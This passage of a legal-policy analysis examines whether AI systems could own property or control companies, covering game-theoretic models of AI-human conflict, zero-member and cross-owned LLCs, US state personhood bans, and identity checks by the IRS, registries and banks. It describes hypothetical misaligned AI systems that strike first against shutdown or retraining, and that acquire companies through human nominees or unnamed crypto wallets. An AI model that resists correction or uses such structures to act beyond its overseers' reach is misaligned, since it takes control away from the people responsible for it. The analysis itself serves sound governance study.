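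They assume some AI systems will be about as capable as people and will have goals that people don't share. Humans can switch off or retrain such a system, which would stop it from achieving its goals. The system therefore has a reason to strike first. Humans can anticipate this, which gives them a reason to strike first too.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each pair lists the humans' payoff first.

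| | AI systems hold back | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 without trade; 5, 5 with trade | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, if humans hold back, an AI system gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

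Suppose the two sides can trade. A human hires an AI system for a small job and pays it, and the system spends the money on computing power. Neither side risks much on any one deal, but the gains add up over the years, and an attack would end all future gains. In the table, this raises the value of peace from 3 to 5. An AI system that expects humans to hold back now does better by holding back too, because it gets 5 from peace and only 4 from attacking.

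The trade depends on legal rights, because an AI system won't work for pay if the customer can refuse to pay or a court will let anyone take the system's earnings. Salib and Goldstein expect much less from a bare right not to suffer needless harm, like the protections some animals have, since it gives the AI system no ongoing gains that it could lose.

Trade makes peace possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. With larger gains from trade, holding back can be better even when the other side will probably attack. If trade raised the value of peace to 8, *p* would only have to be above one fifth.

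The AI systems would also have to believe that their rights will last. Delaware's draft lets the legislature amend or repeal the AIC law at any time, which is a sensible precaution for companies that humans own. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the same power is a problem, because an AI system that expects to lose its property next year has little reason to value future trade. Property would also be of little use to a system that its developer could delete at will, so the proposal probably requires limits on the developer's power too. It also has to answer the question in *How to Count AIs*, since a court can't protect the earnings of an AI system with seventeen copies until it knows which of them earned the money.

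### What people would have to sell

Property rights would give AI systems a lawful way to become rich. Suppose they start with 1 percent of all wealth, reinvest everything and grow their holdings by 12 percent a year, while human wealth grows by 5 percent a year because people spend part of their income. The AI systems would own half of everything after about 71 years. If their holdings grew by 30 percent a year, it would take less than 22 years. Owners who would otherwise keep the proceeds of AI work would give up a large part of the future economy in return for a better chance of peace.

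The Malthusian fall in AI wages might slow this down, but AI systems that barely covered their running costs would also have less to lose by ending trade. The proposal seems to work only if AI systems profit enough to value peace but not so much that they soon own nearly everything, and it's not clear how wide that range is.

Trade restrains AI systems only while people have something to offer. The usual argument that they will is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing to design ten battery packs or inspect ten deliveries, while a person can design a tenth of a pack or inspect two deliveries in an hour. The AI system gives up one design for each inspection it does, but the person gives up only a twentieth of a design. The system therefore gains if it gives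 the person half a design for each inspection and uses its own time to design packs.

This shows that trade is better for both sides than leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that the person will earn enough to live on, or that the AI system gains more by trading with her than by taking her land and electricity. Trade also matters less to the system as computing gets cheaper, because it can buy another hour of computing and inspect the deliveries itself. If the AI systems' payoff from peace fell from 5 to 3.5, attacking would again be their better choice whatever humans did. Humans might still benefit enormously from trade, but that would not restrain the AI systems. Trade therefore protects humans most early on, when AI systems still need human workers, factories and power stations.

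### Would AI owners defend human property?

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) gives a different reason for hope, one that doesn't require people to remain useful. AI systems with different goals would need some way to stop robbing and fighting one another. If they used the same courts and property law as humans, taking everything from humans would weaken the rules that protected the AI systems' own wealth. Similarly, workers who seized retirees' savings would have reason to worry about their own retirement.

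This argument applies mainly to AI systems that own something. The manager at Brandt Cells would lose no property if courts stopped enforcing Ruth's rights, but an AI system that owned shares might lose a lot. Older AI systems would have a particular reason to support strict property law, because newer models would soon be able to outsmart them.

But a legal system can protect one group's property while taking another's. Colonial governments carefully enforced land titles among settlers and took land from the people who already lived there. The settlers did not usually expect to lose their own farms next, because everyone could see which group a landowner belonged to. AI owners could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly. Those with enough political influence might be able to take human property legally, by taxing it heavily or changing the rules on who may hold land.

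## Whether the law lets an AI system hold or direct a company

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property would require new legislation. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, concedes that a hundred lawyers would probably all agree that a robot can't currently buy a house for itself. Whatever a program buys belongs to the person or company it acts for. But Bayern thinks American LLC law already allows nearly the same result as letting an AI system own property, because a program can act for a company that no human owns.

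### A company with no members

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) points out that Bitcoin lets software do business without using a bank or acting in a human's name. The software still can't sue a customer or own a building, but an LLC can do both. Bayern's 2019 essay gives four steps for putting software in charge of an LLC. Suppose Ruth Brandt wants a program to resell used battery packs online, with no human in charge.

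1. Ruth registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company will do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the computers and the rights in the software to the company.
4. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The company now owns the program and has to follow its decisions. The program doesn't need to be intelligent, but a court must be able to establish what it decided. Before she leaves, Ruth could also retain a lawyer whose only authority is to defend the company against lawsuits.

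The first and third steps are routine. A court might find the second too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that Ruth can make the agreement as precise as she likes. The main dispute is over the fourth step, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has no members left.

Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that the Uniform Law Commission wrote for states to adopt. Under that act an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the operating agreement can change any rule that the act doesn't list as mandatory, and the 90-day rule isn't on that list. Before resigning, an LLC's last member could therefore write into the agreement that the company will continue indefinitely without members.

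State statutes differ on whether an LLC can exist without members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. New York's statute dissolves an LLC that has no members, with some exceptions. Delaware's dissolves one unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set in the LLC's agreement, though courts might not accept an extremely long period, such as a thousand years.

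Even after the company dissolves, it continues to exist while it collects what it is owed, sells its property and pays its creditors. This winding up can take years, and Bayern notes that a program could direct it too. But the company is supposed to be closing down, so Ruth's program would gain little more than time.

### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would reject the fourth step. By Bayern's account, Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. LLC statutes also assign management to members or managers, which suggests that an LLC must have one or the other. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer took as a sign that the legislature expected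 humans to be in control.

The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern's answer on definitions is also fairly good. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute lets an LLC continue for a while with no members. Under the uniform act, a "member-managed" company is one that isn't "manager-managed", so the label doesn't prove that a member exists. Several states also permit shelf companies, which lawyers register without members and keep until a client needs one.

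A shelf company does no business until it has a member, and Bayern accepts that it differs from a company run by software. A judge could agree with his reading of the definitions and still conclude that legislatures allowed gaps in membership so that somebody could fill them. His best reply is that Virginia sets no deadline for filling them.

Scherer also thought the result was absurd, and courts try not to read statutes in ways that produce absurd results. Bayern responds by asking who would bring the case. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors, who have lost nothing, find out that a robot controls the owner. If a judge dissolved the company, it would be unclear whether the house should go to the seller, who has already received the full price, or to the state. Bayern adds that lawyers once regarded single-owner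 companies as a dubious loophole, but nobody objects to them now.

The house is an easy case, though. If Ruth's company had sold faulty battery packs that started fires and had no money left to pay the victims, they would want the court to find a human who was responsible. The judge would then have a much better reason to question whether Ruth had really left.

Bayern and Scherer were both predicting what courts would do. In his 2019 essay, Bayern cites no ruling on a software-run company with no members, and he says part of Scherer's complaint was that nobody had tried it. A trial court could have decided such a case since then with little notice, because LLC agreements are private and many rulings go unpublished.

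It might be enough for one US state to let an AI system hold or direct a company, because the other states would probably recognize the company. Other countries may be less willing to. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) noted that an American LLC might operate in Germany, but that it was unclear how far other legal systems would tolerate new uses of foreign business forms.

### Companies that own each other

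If a company must have a member, Ruth can use another company. She registers two LLCs, A and B, and adopts an agreement for each under which the company follows the program. She then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and resigns from both.

Each company now has exactly one member, so the 90-day period never starts, and New York's definition causes no problem. In a similar arrangement between corporations, Delaware doesn't let one vote its own shares through another that it controls, because its directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually contain no such rule, and A and B don't need to vote anyway, since both agreements already put the program in charge. This arrangement seems harder to challenge than the company with no members. A judge who wanted to stop it would have to look beyond the formal documents and explain why the chain of ownership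 must end with a human.

Ruth could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, who are each paid a little to join. The agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and the founder pays 20 to vote no every time. At most 980 can vote yes, so no change can pass. Four friends who all supported the project could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote and promising not to interfere.

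Courts can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do. One New York appeals court held that a company can be dissolved only if it is unable to achieve the purpose stated in its operating agreement. If that purpose is to sell battery packs and the program is selling plenty of them, the deadlock is not grounds for dissolution.

For a ban on AI-owned companies, an LLC whose members have no power is a bigger problem than an LLC with no members. An official who asked who owned this LLC would receive a list of 1,000 real people who were truly members but controlled nothing. A less scrupulous founder could instead give a false name. Someone would then have to discover and prove the lie, normally without access to the operating agreement.

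### Who may direct a company

Corporations have stricter rules about who can direct them. In Delaware every director must be a natural person. In the United Kingdom at least one must be, but the others can be companies. Parliament passed a rule in 2015 that would require all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but ministers had not brought it into force a decade later. A British company could therefore have one human director and one corporate director that follows a program's advice on everything. The human would still owe a director's duties, even while doing none of the work.

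British law also recognises a shadow director, a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. If Ruth had been secretly instructing Colin Marsh, the nominee who held Brandt Cells for an AI system, she could have been a shadow director of a British company. An AI system that did the same wouldn't fit the definition, because it isn't a person.

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that American law requires the managers of corporations to be human but allows companies to manage other kinds of firm, including LLCs. A program can't be an LLC's manager in its own name, but one LLC can manage another, and the managing LLC's operating agreement can leave every decision to a program. LLC law doesn't require a human director anywhere in that arrangement.

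Rhee wants the law to make suitable AI systems legal persons and then let them manage private firms that aren't corporations, which are less regulated. The AI systems would be subject to federal registration, capital requirements and rules for removing them. He would keep human directors for corporations because corporations can do more harm to the rest of society.

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nothing should run a business unless it can owe fiduciary duties and answer for breaking them, an added condition that no present system obviously meets. People who run a firm owe it these duties, such as the loyalty and care that Ruth owes Brandt Cells as a director. Rhee calls an AI manager that can't do so a "nonstarter". The AI would have to be a legal person, since otherwise the firm would have nobody to sue. The owners could write the duties into a contract,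 reserve certain decisions for themselves, monitor the manager and keep the power to remove it.

Ruth can already do most of this with the AI manager at Brandt Cells without making it a legal person. She can limit what it does, monitor it and dismiss it, but she can't sue it. How much that matters depends on whether a lawsuit would change the manager's behavior, and a system with no property couldn't pay her damages.

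Delaware law complicates Rhee's argument, because an LLC agreement there can remove a manager's fiduciary duties almost completely, so some humans already run firms without them. Those humans still have to obey the criminal law and keep their contracts, though, and they can go to prison. Rhee's argument gives legislatures a good reason not to let present AI systems hold the title of manager, but it does little to stop a founder who doesn't need the title. The LLC in Bayern's four steps has no separate manager to owe fiduciary duties and no members to receive them, and the safeguards Rhee describes all depend on an owner who is willing to use them.

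### Contracts that software makes

An AI system can commit a company to contracts without being a manager or a legal person. DeMott's view that a program is an instrument of its user explains why, and American statutes reach the same result. The main one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. New York has its own statute, and federal law contains a similar rule. Under the uniform act, two programs can make a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the programs. If Ruth's ordering system and the supplier's sales system agree overnight on $2 million worth of cathode powder, Brandt Cells owes the money.

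Under the act, a person who types the wrong number while buying from a company's program may be able to cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. But the act has no special rule for a program that does something its own user never expected.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, dealt with that problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a program's action counts as the action of the person who uses the program for that purpose. Under another provision, the supplier couldn't rely on the powder order if Ruth could not reasonably have expected her system to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for far more powder than the factory can use might meet that test. The model law has no force in a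 country that hasn't adopted it.

These rules provide most of the legal basis needed for the stories in which humans lose control of companies they still own. The automated companies in Critch's version 1a can negotiate at machine speed, and every deal is binding because each program acts for a company, even if the law treats the programs only as tools. The rules do require a person or legal entity for the contract to bind, but Bayern's LLC with no members would count.

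A DAO that hasn't registered as a company is in a weaker legal position. In 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, was a "person" that a financial regulator could sue. Other judges in the state have let lawsuits proceed on the theory that a DAO's token holders are business partners, which could make them personally liable for its debts.

Several states let DAOs avoid this by registering. In 2018 Vermont created a type of LLC that can use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance, and Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah later passed statutes written for DAOs. As first passed in 2021, Wyoming's statute required a DAO's smart contracts to be updatable and dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year.

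These statutes give legal status to organizations that largely run on code, but they assume that the organizations have members. In many DAOs, anyone who holds tokens is a member, and a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't reveal whether a human or an AI system has the keys. The DAO that buys real estate companies in Critch's version 1d might be able to register in one of these states if a human filed the forms.

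### State laws against AI personhood

Other American laws do the opposite and deny that an AI system can be a person. Most of them did not begin as attempts to regulate AI-run companies, and AI ended up on a list of things denied personhood, along with animals, rivers and the weather. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a robot brothel. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that a similar bill in Washington State followed a vote in the city of Everett to give legal rights to the Snohomish River.

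A 2022 Idaho law provides that AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). The law does not affect any company or other organization that Idaho recognized as a legal person before July 1, 2022.

Utah's law took effect in May 2024. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity may not grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) shows that the ban applies to courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies and other public bodies that make rules or decide cases. Legal personhood includes the rights and duties of companies as well as those of individuals, so Utah's courts can't treat an AI system as a corporation. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project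 asks a court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional, and The Regulatory Review described the case as still pending in June 2026.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records. The bill as filed kept corporations and other companies within the definition. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentioned companies that had named AI-powered robots as chief executives. But this exclusion blocks such appointments only where another rule requires a chief executive to be a person.

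The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota among the states with a law denying personhood to AI, but Liebman shows that this is misleading. The original bill would have denied personhood to both AI and corporations. Legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes.

Two bills go much further than the laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and any legal capacity to own or control property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and would stop them from serving as directors, officers or managers. It was still in a House committee in April 2026 and will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends on December 31. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a committee's version of two 2026 bills, has almost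 the same bans.

A simpler bill in Oklahoma would have denied personhood to AI while protecting existing companies. The state's House passed it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and it went to a committee in April, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026). It appears to have failed, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had passed almost no AI legislation that year.

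None of the three laws in force would obviously affect Marsh. He is human, the shares are in his name, and he is the only director. If a Utah court ruled on a dispute about Brandt Cells, it would be recognizing Marsh and the company as persons, and it wouldn't have to address the AI system that instructs Marsh.

| State | Status | What the text covers | Does it reach a company an AI controls through a nominee? |
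|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI | No |
| Utah | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court | Public bodies can't grant or recognize AI personhood | No |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI and software are not a "person" in the state's code | No |
| Ohio, HB 469 | Bill, in House committee in April 2026 | No personhood, property, or office in a company | Possibly, by assigning the assets to someone else |
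| Missouri, HB 1746 and 1769 | 2026 bill, committee version | Nearly the same as Ohio's | Possibly, in the same way |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Passed the House in March 2026, apparently not enacted | No personhood for AI | No |

The laws may have slightly more effect on a company that software runs openly. Liebman notes that Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI, and that the state should repeal it. A court might decide that treating such a company as a person amounts to giving personhood to the AI system. But the statute doesn't mention software-controlled companies, and the simpler reading is that the company is a person and the program is its property.

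Ohio's bill comes closest to applying to Marsh. It would assign everything that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. The money in the AI system's wallet would then belong to a human or a company, and perhaps so would the shares that Marsh bought with it. The developer of a system that had escaped its control might therefore own a battery factory. But the developer, deployer and operator may be three different parties, and the bill doesn't rank them.

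The same clause would have little effect on Bayern's LLC. Ruth transferred the program to the company before she left, so the company itself operates it, and the assets would stay with the company. Missouri's version makes this explicit by allowing a "legally recognized" organization to be the responsible party. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company or "key stakeholders" who had set up a company with too little money to avoid paying damages. A company with no members has no parent, although a court might decide that Ruth was still a stakeholder.

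The ban on AI managers could do more damage to Bayern's plan. Ohio's bill bars an AI system from "serv[ing] as" a manager or filling a "similar role", and a judge might apply those words to a program that makes all of a company's decisions. If the judge then struck out the clause that put the program in charge, the company would have no members and nobody with authority to act for it. Ruth could try to avoid this by registering the company in Virginia. She could also keep her seat and sign whatever the program recommends, since the bill doesn't prohibit a human manager from always following an AI system's advice.

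A law that dealt with Marsh would have to regulate what he does, because the AI system can't be a defendant. For example, it could criminalize holding shares or serving as a director on the instructions of a system that acts for no human. Prosecutors would have to prove where his instructions came from, and Marsh might not know, because messages from an AI system can look exactly like messages from a rich person who values privacy.

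## Whether banks, tax offices and registries require a person behind a company

Suppose a court accepts Bayern's argument, and Ruth Brandt's battery-resale program ends up in charge of an LLC with no members. The company exists in law, but it will struggle to pay a supplier by bank transfer or put anyone on a payroll. It needs a tax number and a bank account, and both applications require a person's name, which an AI system acting alone can't provide.

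### Registering the company

Most American states will register an LLC without asking who owns it. New York is a partial exception, but its LLC Transparency Act took effect with a narrower scope than legislators first intended (Pillsbury, 2026). States do want somebody who can receive legal papers. Ohio, for example, requires an out-of-state corporation doing business there to appoint an agent. If that agent is a company, the Ohio Revised Code (2025) requires it to have an office where an authorized individual is generally present during business hours, but that individual may know nothing about the corporation except its address.

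The Corporate Transparency Act, the 2021 law that LoPucki had not expected to pass, was supposed to give the Treasury the names of companies' beneficial owners. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The permanent rule took effect on August 14, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the change as relief for millions of law-abiding owners that does not compromise national security.

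The law now covers only a small fraction of the companies it originally did. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, urged the Treasury to address the gaps in its ownership information (Holland & Knight, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27. Their complaint says the law originally covered more than 32 million companies and now covers fewer than 30,000 (Land Line, *BOI reporting*, 2026).

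The states also want to block the Treasury's plan to delete by February 2027 the reports that American owners had already filed, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). The exemption stays in force during the case, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If the Treasury deletes the reports, a federal official looking for American companies with no human owner will have no national list to start from.

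Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Companies House (2025), the national registry, announced that from November 18, 2025, new directors must verify their identity before setting up a company or joining the board of an existing one. The same law covers "people with significant control", roughly the British term for beneficial owners. They prove their identity with photo identification such as a passport. Existing directors and owners had a year to comply.

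By November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met Companies House's identity check requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). People had verified their identities for 12.18 million roles, about 86 percent of those due, leaving roughly 2 million overdue. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) notes that these figures count roles rather than individuals, and one person can hold several.

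Prosecutors have started to enforce the rule. In September a London court convicted three directors and fined them between £80 and £307. One of them, Marc Dillon, had verified his own identity but had let a colleague keep acting as a director without verifying hers (Mondaq, *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*, 2026). Fines this small won't deter a profitable fraud. The registry may do more good by blocking suspicious incorporations, and it says better detection has prevented more than 2,700 of them.

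The British check should expose a director who doesn't exist. It is less useful against Colin Marsh, the nominee who held Brandt Cells for an AI system, because he is a real man with a passport and the check doesn't establish who makes his decisions. It also doesn't yet apply to people who file documents on a company's behalf, because Companies House has postponed that requirement until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law – UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026).

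### The tax number

An American company uses an employer identification number (EIN) to file its taxes, and banks generally ask for it when the company applies for an account, as JD Supra explains. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), for the EIN application, require every applicant to name a "responsible party", who must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. The responsible party is whoever ultimately owns or controls the company and can in practice direct its money. This person normally gives a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, but foreigners who can't get one are exempt.

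The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* says a company must not list a nominee as its responsible party and must report any change within 60 days.

This definition comes closer than most company law to describing the kind of power the failure stories are about. Ruth would still meet it at Brandt Cells under the AI manager, because she can dismiss the manager and decide how to spend the money. Marsh is a harder case because he has the legal power to spend the company's money, but if he only signs what the AI system sends him, he looks a lot like the nominees the IRS excludes. The LLC with no members has nobody it could correctly name.

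Until 2019, the IRS let a company name another company as its responsible party. Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019) warned that ending this practice could seriously delay the formation of companies, especially by people outside the United States. Under the new policy, neither of Bayern's two LLCs that own each other can serve as the other's responsible party.

The IRS issues only one employer identification number per responsible party per day. It says the limit is meant to be fair to taxpayers, but the limit would also slow down an AI system trying to set up thousands of companies, because one cooperative human could be the responsible party for at most 365 new ones a year.

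The IRS relies heavily on what applicants write, which is a weakness. People who apply online can receive a number immediately, which leaves little time to investigate whether the named person controls anything. Some paperwork can still be checked afterwards, because anyone who files online for somebody else must keep a copy of the form signed by the responsible party, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*.

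### The bank account

Banks have to check more than the IRS does. FinCEN, the Treasury office that combats money laundering, requires a bank to identify a company's beneficial owners and verify their identities when the company first opens an account. These include anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company where nobody owns 25 percent therefore still has to name a person who helps run it. Ruth's LLC would have no owner to list and, unless a human agreed to help run it, no manager either.

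The bank must check again if it learns something that casts doubt on what it was told, and it must watch the account for suspicious transactions. If Marsh's bank discovered that he took his orders from software, it would have good reason to check again, and he would have no human boss to name.

This barrier is recent. American banks had no duty to identify the people behind their corporate customers before May 11, 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*. It has also become slightly weaker. Banks used to repeat the check each time a company opened another account, but FinCEN dropped that requirement in an order that took effect on February 13, 2026 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). FinCEN thought the change was unlikely to undermine the system, and it is probably right, since the first check remains. But regulators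 created this barrier by rule and can weaken it the same way, without any legislature deciding that AI systems should own companies.

Stripe, which processes card payments for businesses, now lets AI agents check balances, settle invoices and move funds inside an account that belongs to a business, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026). The business decides what its agent may do and which payments need a person's approval. Vlad Stan, the only employee of a Stripe customer called Kubrio, has an agent that sends him a report on the accounts each morning. He plans to let it pay contractors too, but he will still approve every payment.

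### How often firms ask for identification

These rules do little if the people who are supposed to ask for identification don't ask. In the field experiment that LoPucki cites, described in *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients do ask. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed the firms for help forming a company confidentially, sending each firm about two requests on average.

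The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some versions seemed to come from low-risk customers, while others contained warning signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules that require identification.

LoPucki noted that almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for photo identification. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had pressed the havens to improve.

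The emails did not go as far as a purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment is also more than ten years old and covered company-formation firms, which may be less careful than banks. Still, it is the best reason not to assume that a written rule works in practice. Britain's new system depends partly on the same industry, because people can verify their identity through an authorized firm, such as an accountant, instead of the government's website.

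### Did Manfred form its own company?

In spring 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, said that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio LLC, obtained an EIN and opened an insured bank account. Manfred also had a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank believed this was the first time an AI agent had started and completed the legal formation of its own company (Griffin 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

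ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, built it through Fraction Software, a company in Kent, Ohio, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a technology vendor. Most of the story comes from Conder himself. Griffin's report relies on his emailed statement and a video interview, and doesn't identify the bank, the LLC's members or the responsible party on the tax form.

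| Claim | Evidence | Human required by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manfred formed an Ohio LLC | ClawBank's statement; the state's public register could confirm that the company exists | Someone to receive legal papers, but no named owner |
| The LLC has an EIN | ClawBank's statement; the IRS keeps applications confidential | A natural person as responsible party |
| The LLC has an insured bank account | ClawBank's statement; Griffin names no bank | At least one person whose identity the bank has verified |
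| Manfred has a cryptocurrency wallet | ClawBank's statement | None |
| Manfred did all this autonomously | Conder's statement | Not a question that any of these offices asks |

If the LLC has its tax number and bank account, and everyone followed the rules, then at least one human gave his name to both the IRS and a bank. It was presumably Conder, though Griffin doesn't say so. Griffin writes that American law still ties ownership to people or registered entities, and that a human developer is behind ClawBank. If no human gave his name to both the IRS and the bank, somebody gave one of them false information. That would be evidence that a check failed, but it wouldn't make Manfred an owner.

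ClawBank may well have automated the paperwork. BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred completed the IRS's online form and received the number within seconds. Filling in such a form is mostly a matter of typing known facts into boxes, which AI systems can do, and the person named on the form doesn't have to be the one typing. The company had little business to run then, since Conder was still working on the feature that would let Manfred trade cryptocurrency.

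### Meow's companies for AI agents

Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, sells a similar service and has published more about what the human does. Some coverage suggests that no human is involved. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) reported that an agent could apply for an account and complete the identity checks from a single prompt.

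Meow describes the process differently. According to Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, the customer answers four questions, about the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner, and then verifies their identity through Plaid, an outside service. About fifteen minutes later, the LLC exists and has an account, for which Grasshopper Bank provides the banking services.

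Crawford recommends that every agent have "its own LLC", but the customer's parent company owns 100 percent of each LLC and receives its revenue. The separate companies keep the bookkeeping simple and limit the losses from a lawsuit or a hijacked agent. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, adds that agents can't move money on their own by default. The customer decides whether they can send wires and sets limits on each payment and on the daily total.

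So Meow's agents are operators, and the owner is a human who has passed a bank's identity check. The rules would let that owner raise the limits and stop reading the reports. Ruth could put a hundred agents in charge of a hundred LLCs and still answer every official's questions truthfully. Setting up the companies would probably take her a hundred days because of the IRS limit, although Crawford writes that each one takes only fifteen minutes.

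For the same reason, identity checks would not stop versions 1a to 1c of Critch's Production Web, where each company still has people it can name.

### Wallets that need no name

The AI system that bought Brandt Cells through Marsh kept its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, the one item on Manfred's list that requires no human. A wallet is basically a pair of very long numbers called keys. The public key works somewhat like an account number, and the private key authorizes payments. A computer can generate both in a moment without applying to anybody. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that each payment has a valid digital signature, but they have no way to check whether a person or a program produced it.

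A self-held wallet is one whose owner keeps the private key. No bank or exchange holds the money, so no company is in a position to ask who the owner is.

A lender may still require a person behind an AI borrower. A start-up called Bank of Bots announced what it described as the first loan to an AI agent, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key and received digital dollars in a self-held wallet, but its human operator had to pass the identity check.

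Someone who converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money faces identity checks again. Exchanges have duties under anti-money-laundering law and normally identify their customers, and the dollars must then go into a bank account. American regulators want to extend similar duties to more of the system. Akin's *CryptoLink newsletter May 2026 updates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the board of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, approved a proposed rule for the stablecoin issuers it supervises. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.

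An AI system that hasn't converted its money can most easily buy online services, because some sellers accept payments directly from software. The Miami Herald cites a count of nearly 500,000 active AI wallets using one payment system, x402, which had handled more than $600 million by early 2026. The count comes from a cryptocurrency news site, and it doesn't show how many of those wallets had a person behind them. Large cloud computing companies usually want a payment card or a business account, which involves a bank.

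Premises and staff are harder to get anonymously. A landlord wants to know who will be responsible for the rent and any damage, and an employer in the United States needs an EIN to run a payroll. A company that rents premises and hires staff also has a building that officials can visit and workers they can question.

In Critch's version 1d, the DAOs could therefore get through the early months while naming very few people. The difficulty would start when one of them buys controlling shares in real estate companies and hires 100,000 carpenters, since stockbrokers have to identify their corporate customers much as banks do. By then the DAO is rich enough to find a person willing to hold the shares for it, but they would be in that person's name, and he could refuse to hand over the houses.

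## Whether AI systems can run a business today

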